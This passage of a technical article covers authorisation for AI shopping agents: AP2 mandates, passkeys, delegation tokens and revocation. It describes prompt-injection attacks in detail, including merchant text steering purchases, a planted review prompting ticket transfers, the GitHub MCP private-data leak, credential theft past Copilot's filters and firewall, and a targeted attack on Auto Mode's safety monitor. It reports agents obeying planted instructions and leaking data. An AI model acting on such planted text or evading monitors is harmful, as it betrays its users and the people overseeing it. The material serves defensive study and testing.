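| The agent buys two tickets at €95 each | Railway | The mandate allows one item, although €190 is within the price limit |
| The seller is rail-tools.example | Credential provider | It isn't an allowed payee |
| The agent tries at 18:05 | Both | The open mandates have expired |
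| The agent moves the expiry time to 20:00 | Both | The signature on the open mandates no longer verifies |
| Someone alters the checkout after the railway signs it | Railway | The hash doesn't match |
| Another agent presents Ana's mandates | Both | It can't sign with the key they name |
| The agent buys a second ticket for €189 with the same mandates | Only a company that remembers the first purchase | Every signature and limit is in order |

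In the last case, AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule only works if the agent obeys it, and AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, so the railway should store a hash of each open mandate it has accepted until that mandate expires. This works for Ana because she allowed only one seller. If she had allowed two railways, a dishonest agent could use the mandates once at each and spend up to €400. Neither railway would notice, so the credential provider would have to detect the reuse.

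A verifier must also reject any mandate containing a limit it doesn't understand. If Ana's mandate said "standard class only" in a format the railway didn't support, the railway would have to refuse the purchase or ask her to approve it directly. Verifiable Intent is less strict. Software enforces limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but descriptions such as brand or size are only for information.

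None of these checks helps if an agent can buy without a mandate, which would be a downgrade like those that phishers use against passkeys. UCP (2026), the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, requires the merchant to refuse a checkout that lacks a mandate once both sides have declared that they support mandates.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Most published attacks on AP2 influence the agent before it signs rather than attacking the cryptography. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests three such attacks. In each, a malicious merchant writes text into its own product listings, while the user, the shopping agent and the credential provider are honest.

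| What the merchant's text makes the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Build a cart that differs from what the user saw | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive item because of a factual claim, such as one about stock | 73.3% |

These rates are for Gemini Flash-Lite, the line of small models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The attack with a factual claim also worked to some degree on all seventeen Google models in the study and on Google's consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so a model can apparently learn to resist it. Price, vendor and general ability didn't predict resistance, which makes it hard for a buyer to choose a safe model.

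The payment-method attack works because the sample agent looks up payment methods by calling a function with the user's email address, which the model supplies. The lookup happens before any mandate exists, so no mandate can prevent the attack. It is the same mistake as letting a model supply the name of the service to be signed. Louck and colleagues fix it in a similar way, by no longer letting the model supply the address and by tying each lookup to the session that requested it.

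They also compare the cart with the listing the agent saw. In their tests, these two measures blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any honest purchases. The measures can't block the third attack, because a cart with the more expensive item matches the listing. Their system instead asks the user to confirm spending that the original instruction didn't clearly allow.

A mandate does limit the damage. Suppose the railway's page falsely claims that its €89 tickets have sold out, and Ana's agent pays €189 instead. Every check passes, and she overpays by €100. With her limit of €200, the most such a lie could cost her is €111. AP2 is designed to deal with prompt injection in this way because, according to its security document, preventing it is infeasible.

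But the limits only help if somebody sets them. Louck and colleagues found that one of the two sample shopping agents in version 0.2, the one for purchases where the user is present, creates mandates with no limits, and that AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The missing limits matter less here because the user can still look at the final cart and refuse it, but copying that code into an agent that shops alone would be a serious mistake.

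Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 more broadly, listing 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and rating eight of them as high risk in at least one. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats. They concluded that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's wishes if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

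An older problem was replay, in which an attacker uses a mandate again or attaches it to a different transaction. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposed a trusted program in front of the merchant to check each mandate's context. According to Louck and colleagues, this program uses single-use nonces and adds about 3.8 milliseconds. Version 0.2 of AP2 added its own defences against replay.

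All of this evidence is weaker than the proofs for FIDO2. Aviv and colleagues assume that the cryptography is sound and that developers implement it correctly, and look for threats elsewhere. Louck and colleagues checked some properties by machine, but these were properties of their own defence, not of AP2 as a whole.

### Signing the mandate with a passkey

Ana could use the passkey she already has to sign the mandate. A WebAuthn challenge can be any string of bytes, so a page could hash the mandate, use the 32-byte result as the challenge, and ask her to approve. The signature would then cover the mandate, and anyone with the mandate, the client data, the authenticator data and Ana's public key could check that they match.

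The name binding that protects her logins also limits a page at agentco.example to her passkey for agentco.example. The railway doesn't have that passkey's public key, so it can't verify a signature made with it.

If the railway accepted passkeys that AgentCo registered, it would have to trust AgentCo's claim that the key is Ana's and not one that AgentCo made itself. AP2 mentions passkeys as a possible way to approve mandates in future but doesn't define how this would work.

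The shortcut works better if the railway's own page makes the request, because the railway knows her public key and the origin is correct. Ana could visit rail.example in the morning, approve a mandate there and leave the rest to her agent. But she would have to do this at each seller, which is tedious if she wants her agent to compare ten.

Even then, Ana can't be sure what she is signing. Her phone receives only a hash of the client data, not the mandate, so it shows an ordinary passkey prompt without the limits. A tampered page could display "at most €200" while requesting a signature on a mandate for €2,000. It could also present the request as a login, since both signatures have the type "webauthn.get". The railway's server should therefore create the mandate itself, add a random value before hashing it, and record whether each challenge is for a login or a mandate. This prevents an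 attacker from reusing a signature for another purpose, but Ana still can't see the limits on a screen she can trust.

OASNT, an individual draft submitted to the IETF in July 2026, addresses the display problem. It requires a key in the device's secure hardware to sign both a hash of the action and a hash of the text that the device showed the user. If the signature covered only the action, an attacker could change the action after the user read the text and before the device computed the hash.

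Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C extension of WebAuthn, solves the problem for single payments. Ana's bank registers a passkey for payments. When she pays at rail.example, the railway's page can request a signature from the bank's passkey, which it couldn't do in an ordinary login. The browser displays the payee, the amount and the card in its own window, and writes the same details into the client data. It also sets the type to "payment.get", so the railway can't use the signature to log in to her bank. The bank checks the signature and the details.

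| | Mandate hash as a passkey challenge | Secure Payment Confirmation | Verifiable Intent, with Ana absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shows Ana the terms | The web page | The browser | Software that her card provider trusts |
| What her signature covers | A hash, and the site that asked | One payee, one amount and one card | Limits, and the agent's key |
| Who can check it | The site that registered the passkey | The bank that registered the passkey | Any company that trusts the card provider |
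| When she must approve | Before the agent starts | At the moment of payment | Before the agent starts |

Secure Payment Confirmation has the better display but doesn't suit an absent user, because it confirms one fixed payment and has no field for a price limit, a deadline or an agent's key. It could still be useful when an agent reaches the limit of what Ana authorized and has to go back to her.

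### What the FIDO Alliance has published

Passkeys may eventually support this directly. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent as a basis for new standards. Its Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate to agents more generally. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, one aim is to let agents sign in for users without holding the users' credentials.

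Neither group appears to have published a draft specification yet. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), the Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described the main pieces as future work, including phishing-resistant ways to authorise an agent, cryptographic proof for merchants, and limits that users can revoke. For now, developers have to work from AP2 0.2 and the 0.1 draft of Verifiable Intent, both of which will probably change.

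In a parallel project, EMVCo, the technical body behind chip cards, has requested comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give merchants, card issuers and networks information they don't routinely exchange today about what the consumer authorised.

### Agents that pass authority on

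Ana's agent could hand the booking to a specialised agent, which calls a tool server, which calls the railway. AP2 leaves delegation between agents out of scope, so other designs have to cover it.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a chain of signed tokens. In its example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent a token that lets it reserve flights for up to $1,500, and gives other agents tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport. Each token is tied to the key of the agent that receives it and refers to the token above it. An airline can follow the chain back to the user and check that every step narrows the authority.

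Checking this requires knowledge of the subject. Any program can calculate that 1,500 is less than 5,000, but it needs information about train tickets to determine that "off-peak" is narrower than "any train".

Narrowing each token also doesn't limit total spending. If Atlas gave four agents $1,500 each, every agent's token would be narrower than Atlas's own, but together the agents could spend $6,000. The airline and the hotel can't detect this because each sees only one chain. Someone, such as the user's bank, has to keep a running total. For mandates that an agent may use repeatedly, AP2 similarly requires the verifier to add up earlier payments before approving the next one.

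Token exchange records a chain in a simpler way, by nesting one actor inside another. If the railway's tool server exchanges the agent's token for one that it can use at the booking system, the new token might contain:

```
"sub":"ana",
"act":{"sub":"https://tools.rail.example",
       "act":{"sub":"spiffe://agentco.example/booking/agent-417"}}
```

The outer actor is the tool server making the current call, and the inner actor is the agent that called earlier. RFC 8693 requires a service to base its access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The booking system can log agent-417 and use the record in a dispute, but it shouldn't grant or refuse access based on that name.

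This rule makes sense because agent-417 hasn't signed the new token. The authorization server wrote the agent's name there, based on what the tool server submitted. A dishonest tool server that held tokens from several customers might try to combine one customer's subject token with another agent's actor token to create a record of a delegation that never happened. The subject token can name who may act for the user in an optional claim called `may_act`. Without this claim, the authorization server needs its own way to decide whether the two tokens belong together.

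If agent-417 may only spend €200, the authorization server has to write that limit into each new token and never widen it. AAuth sends the request back to Ana's person server for a similar decision at each hop. With a signed chain, the railway can check more for itself. In draft-coetzee-oauth-spt-txn-tokens, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, authority can only narrow along the chain of agents and tools, and a service can verify the chain offline.

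### Cancelling in the middle of a task

Suppose Ana's meeting is cancelled and she withdraws her permission at noon, six hours before the mandate expires. By then her agent has passed part of the job to another agent. The railway may be able to verify the whole chain of delegation without contacting anyone, which is fast, but it won't find out that she has withdrawn her permission.

Subramanian and Sengupta consider revoking a token extremely hard or even impossible if services check tokens purely offline. They think a service should usually check online that a token is still valid, and accept the delay. That check has to cover every token in the chain, because if Ana cancels the coordinating agent's token, the tokens below it should stop working too, even though nobody has cancelled them individually.

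A status list is a compromise in which the issuer publishes a long list with an entry for each token and marks the ones it has revoked. Services download the list from time to time, so they don't need to ask the issuer about each token. If the railway refreshes its copy every ten minutes, Ana's cancellation takes up to ten minutes to reach it. The draft-coetzee proposal uses status lists for individual tokens. An AP2 mandate could include a reference to one, since AP2 allows any claim from the credential format it uses, but AP2's rules for checking a mandate don't cover revocation. AP2 instead recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. In its published example, the open mandate lasts one hour.

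With token exchange, cancelling the original token may not cancel the tokens that came from it. RFC 8693 doesn't link them closely, and leaves each deployment to pass on revocations. If the tool server exchanged Ana's token at 11:55 for one that lasts an hour, the new token could work until 12:55 even if Ana's was cancelled. An authorization server can prevent this by recording which tokens came from which, or by giving the later ones very short lifetimes. With five-minute tokens, the tool server would have to request another by noon, and the authorization server could refuse.

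Revocation does not reverse a completed purchase. Subramanian and Sengupta reduce this risk by splitting the trip into two stages. At first, the agents receive tokens that let them hold seats and rooms but not pay for them. The user then sees the complete plan. If she approves it, Atlas revokes those tokens and issues new ones with exact amounts to spend. If Ana's agent worked this way and she cancelled at noon, the railway would only have to release a seat instead of refunding a ticket the agent had already paid for.

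## Limiting the harm when a genuine agent is deceived

Suppose Ana also lets her agent manage her existing bookings. The railway allows customers to transfer a ticket to another passenger, and her mandate covers this. While looking for a train to Leeds, the agent reads a page of travellers' reviews. In one review, an attacker has written an instruction for AI agents to transfer the customer's other tickets to a named passenger. The model follows the instruction, and the runtime sends a request to transfer booking 88.

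The request passes every check described so far. The caller is agent-417, its key has never left the security chip, the signature is fresh and includes the name rail.example, and the mandate permits transfers. The railway therefore transfers Ana's ticket to a stranger.

This is prompt injection, and authentication can't detect it. If Ana had wanted a friend to have the ticket, the runtime would have sent the same signed request, so the railway has to treat both cases alike.

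### The confused deputy

Programs had this problem long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, where it also kept statistics on how customers used the programming language. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could record these statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging information, and one customer named the billing file, (SYSX)BILL. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the debugging information overwrote the bills.

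The operating system had correctly identified the program making the request, so better authentication would not have helped. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from Tymshare to write statistics and authority from the customer to write debugging output, but no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file.

Checking file names didn't solve this. Some customers might have legitimate access to files in SYSX, so the compiler couldn't refuse every file there, and refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

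Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no such capability to give.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents too, but they are harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have given each the right authority. A model reads Ana's request, the reviews and the results of its tool calls as one body of text, and nobody can reliably tell which part led to a particular action. If the agent holds one capability for reading reviews and another for transferring booking 88, a review may still lead it to transfer the booking.

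*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of confused deputy attack, in which untrusted content causes an agent to misuse the user's authority. It proposes tracking who delegated authority to whom and, separately, where each piece of text came from, then checking both at every tool call. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) similarly connects these attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted results. But a runtime can usually establish only that the model read a stranger's review before it asked for a transfer, not whether the review influenced the request. Blocking every action that follows a stranger's text would stop most useful agents from working.

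### A person can make the same mistake

Passkeys don't prevent the equivalent fraud against people either. Suppose Ana gets an email that appears to come from her builder and gives new bank details. She logs in to her real bank with her passkey and sends £2,000 to the fraudster. The bank has correctly identified its customer, and she intended to make the payment, but only because she believed the email came from her builder.

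The defences against this kind of fraud work after the login. A bank can cap payments, delay the first payment to a new account or ask the customer to check the details by phone. The same measures suit agents, and software can apply them more strictly. A bank would annoy Ana if it let her pay only one company before six o'clock, but she might want that limit on her agent. Agents also need tighter limits because planted text can deceive every copy of an agent that reads it, at any hour.

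### Private data in a public pull request

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this kind of attack on GitHub's official MCP server (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The test user had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game, and ran Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop application, connected to the GitHub server.

The researchers posted an issue, a report that anyone can file, in the public repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained in it that the author deserved more recognition and asked the reader to look through all the author's repositories and write about them. When the user then asked the agent to look at the open issues, it collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. This revealed the names of private projects,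 the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The credential belonged to the user. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's account, so the agent could reach private repositories as well as the public one. The attacker didn't steal a token or exploit a bug in the server's code.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Careful checking would have stopped the attack, but the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow" (DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*).

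GitHub (2025) later added a scan for secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan can catch an API key before it leaks, but it probably wouldn't catch someone's salary.

### Comment and Control

The second incident, also a demonstration by researchers, did involve stolen credentials. The researcher Aonan Guan disclosed the attack in April 2026, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). It worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically when something happens in a repository.

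Each agent read text that outsiders could write, such as the title of a pull request, and could run commands on a machine that also held the project's credentials. The attacker's text made the agent find those credentials and publish them on GitHub. Posting the text was enough to start the attack on the Anthropic and Google agents, but GitHub's Copilot had to be assigned the attacker's issue by someone on the project first. The instructions in that issue were invisible on the normal page.

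Guan's own report, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), lists the credentials at risk, including the project's API keys for Anthropic's and Google's models, several GitHub tokens and any other secret the job could reach. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from outside copies of a repository, but some projects override this.

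GitHub had put three further defences around Copilot: a filter on the credentials that commands could read, a scan for secrets, and a network firewall. Guan got past all of them. The firewall couldn't stop the leak because the agent needed access to GitHub to deliver its work, and the credentials left by the same route.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one command, but Guan points out that another command does the same thing. Google added warnings to the model's instructions, and GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design. All three paid Guan a bounty, but none published a security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. In August, researchers showed similar attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that customers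 could inherit the weakness because the vendors shipped similar default settings.

The table shows how the measures from earlier sections would probably have affected each attack.

| Measure | GitHub MCP | Comment and Control |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey login by the account owner | No effect | No effect |
| Service's name in each signature | No effect, because GitHub was the right service | No effect, for the same reason |
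| Signing key that the agent's process can't read | No effect, because the real agent made the requests | Prevents copying, but the agent could misuse the key during the job |
| Short-lived credentials | No effect, because the leak happened during the session | Gives the thief less time |
| Access to one repository | Prevents the leak | Limits what a stolen GitHub token can reach |
| Only the tools the task needs | Prevents the leak if the agent can't open pull requests | Prevents this theft if the agent can't run commands |

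Ganesan expects the Agent Authenticator to contain the first attack and block the second, but this expectation is based on the design, not on tests. Whether the first attack is contained also depends on the mandate. A developer who wants an agent to work on a public and a private repository has to name both in the mandate, which might then permit a leak from one to the other. Blocking the second attack would prevent credentials from leaking, but the attacker would still control a security reviewer that could report malicious code as safe.

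### How often planted text succeeds

Developers need these restrictions because models don't reliably ignore planted instructions, although the best models now resist most attacks in standard tests. *FrontierBreach*, a late-2026 benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, inserts attacks modelled on real ones into long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It tests whether the attacker achieves a serious result, such as stealing data, deploying ransomware or changing a system without permission.

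| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

All models ran at medium effort. The percentages are consistent with about 210 trials per model, apparently 42 cases run five times each. Neighbouring models at the top have overlapping intervals, so their exact order is uncertain. In October, OpenAI reported a similar figure for GPT-6 Sol, 97.13% robustness against instructions hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

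These rates are low for a model, but a signature scheme that accepted one forgery in 42 would be useless as a security check.

Attackers can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model, which strong attacks broke 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be

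```
1 − 0.953^10  ≈ 0.38
1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 0.99
```

The measured rates are lower, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Even so, a single-attempt rate greatly understates the danger from a persistent attacker.

An attacker who studies a particular system can do better still. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). If the 720 test runs were independent, having no successes would give 95% confidence that the true success rate was below about 3/720, or 0.4%. But that limit applies only to attacks like those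 in the test, and Rehberger's was different.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

The simplest remedy is a narrower scope. If Ana's mandate covered only buying one ticket, the railway would refuse to transfer booking 88, however persuasive the review was. But her agent would need her approval whenever the task changed, and the railway would have to offer permissions that specific. Users who tire of the interruptions may grant broad access again.

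Invariant Labs suggests a rule that adapts to the task by letting an agent use any repository, but only one per session. This would have stopped the leak in their demonstration, but it would also stop an agent from copying a bug fix between two projects, which is an ordinary request.

Another option is to separate reading from acting. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. AgentCo could give one agent a credential for public pages and let it read the reviews. A second agent would hold the credential for Ana's account and never see the reviews. The first agent would pass on only a train number and a departure time, because free text could carry the planted instructions to the second agent. The runtime would check the format of both values.

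This requires an extra model run and loses useful detail, such as a review that warns of a broken lift. The attacker could still influence which train the agent picks, but could not transfer Ana's other tickets.

A limit is also more dependable if software outside the model enforces it, because text that deceives the model may also persuade it to ignore its safety instructions. Google's added warnings can fail in this way, but a deceived model still can't run commands if that ability has been removed. Guan recommends listing the tools, secrets and network addresses an agent may use and refusing everything else, much as a company would treat a new employee.

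Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. At Tymshare, the conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen ANDs and ORs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. As with spending, the railway would also need to limit the total number of transfers, because it might reasonably allow one but not twenty in an afternoon. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on totals one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

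### Intent when nobody is there

A person with a passkey has one more safeguard, the touch or PIN, whose purpose NIST calls authentication intent. A login process demonstrates intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button. This requirement makes it harder for malware to use the authenticator without the owner's knowledge. Capturing someone's face with a front-facing camera isn't necessarily enough to demonstrate intent, because the camera may be on for another reason.

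An unattended agent can't supply this evidence. The Agent Authenticator replaces the gesture with its flag indicating that the agent is acting within the mandate. Ana showed intent when she signed the mandate, perhaps hours earlier, and software now checks whether a new request fits it. The railway can tell from the flag that she agreed to this kind of action, but not that she wants this transfer.

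For selected actions, Ana also uses her passkey to approve a summary of the exact request. If she reads the summary, her approval once again shows that she intends the action at the time it happens, and she has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Whether people read what they approve

There is little direct evidence on how carefully people check an agent's requests. Ganesan acknowledges that approving requests can cause fatigue and that user studies are needed to find out whether people review the requests properly.

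The nearest evidence comes from the login studies described earlier. The browser-extension research involved groups of 80 and 20 people, and the study by Ulqinaku and colleagues involved 51. Both suggest that people overlook signs of an attack while busy with something else, but neither shows how people would respond to a clear request to approve a payment.

Because of approval fatigue, NIST's guidelines no longer accept logins in which a user compares two codes and presses "approve". People may approve without comparing the codes, and attackers have exploited this by sending repeated requests until the victim accepted one to stop the interruptions. Users must now transfer a code between the device and the login session, which is hard to do without paying attention. NIST also recommends limiting how many notifications a service sends.

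Some developers are replacing human approval with automatic checks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that the monitors in Anthropic's Auto Mode blocked 96 to 100% of misaligned actions when Anthropic replayed recorded cases. A tired person would probably block fewer, but Rehberger's attack succeeded against the same feature, so agents with monitors still need firm limits.

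The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask for few, specific approvals. If Ana's agent makes 40 calls to book a train, she shouldn't see 40 prompts. Searches can proceed without her, while payments, transfers and changes to her contact details wait for her approval, so an ordinary booking would need one prompt.

The wording of the approval request matters too. "Allow the agent to manage bookings?" gives Ana no reason to refuse, but "Give your 10:45 ticket to J. Smith?" probably would. The GitHub case is harder because opening a pull request looks routine. The user would have needed to see the text the agent was about to publish, ideally with a warning that it came from a private repository. The runtime would have to track where the text came from to provide that warning.

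Asking less often is also risky, because any action missing from the approval list goes ahead on the mandate alone. If a developer forgets to list transfers, a deceived agent could transfer Ana's ticket without asking for approval.

### Planting a harmless instruction

A developer can find out which of these defences works by planting an instruction whose result is easy to reverse. On a test version of the railway's service, the developer writes a review asking agents to transfer a test booking to a second test account, then gives the agent an ordinary task that involves reading the reviews. The logs should show where the transfer stopped.

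| Where it stopped | Evidence | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No transfer call | Everything below, because the test never reached it |
| Runtime | Call refused by a rule | Whether the rule also covers similar tools |
| Authenticator or authorization server | No signature or token for a transfer | Whether the agent holds an older, broader token |
| Railway | Request arrived and failed | Which rule refused it |
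| Person | Prompt declined | Whether other people would decline it |
| Nowhere | The booking moved | Which limit should have applied |

The Agent Authenticator's records would help here, because they distinguish a refusal by a person from one caused by the scope, the service's name or a revoked credential.

A good model will often ignore the review, which leaves the other layers untested. The developer should therefore replace the model with a simple script that always requests the transfer, and repeat the test. If one layer stops the transfer, the developer can switch that layer off and run the test again to see whether another layer would stop it.

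Testing the model itself requires stronger attacks. Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A planted review that fools only a weak model is therefore a poor test of a strong one.

The developer can test the human layer by mixing the planted transfer with genuine requests, sending them to people who have agreed to take part but don't know which request is planted, and counting how many people approve the planted one.
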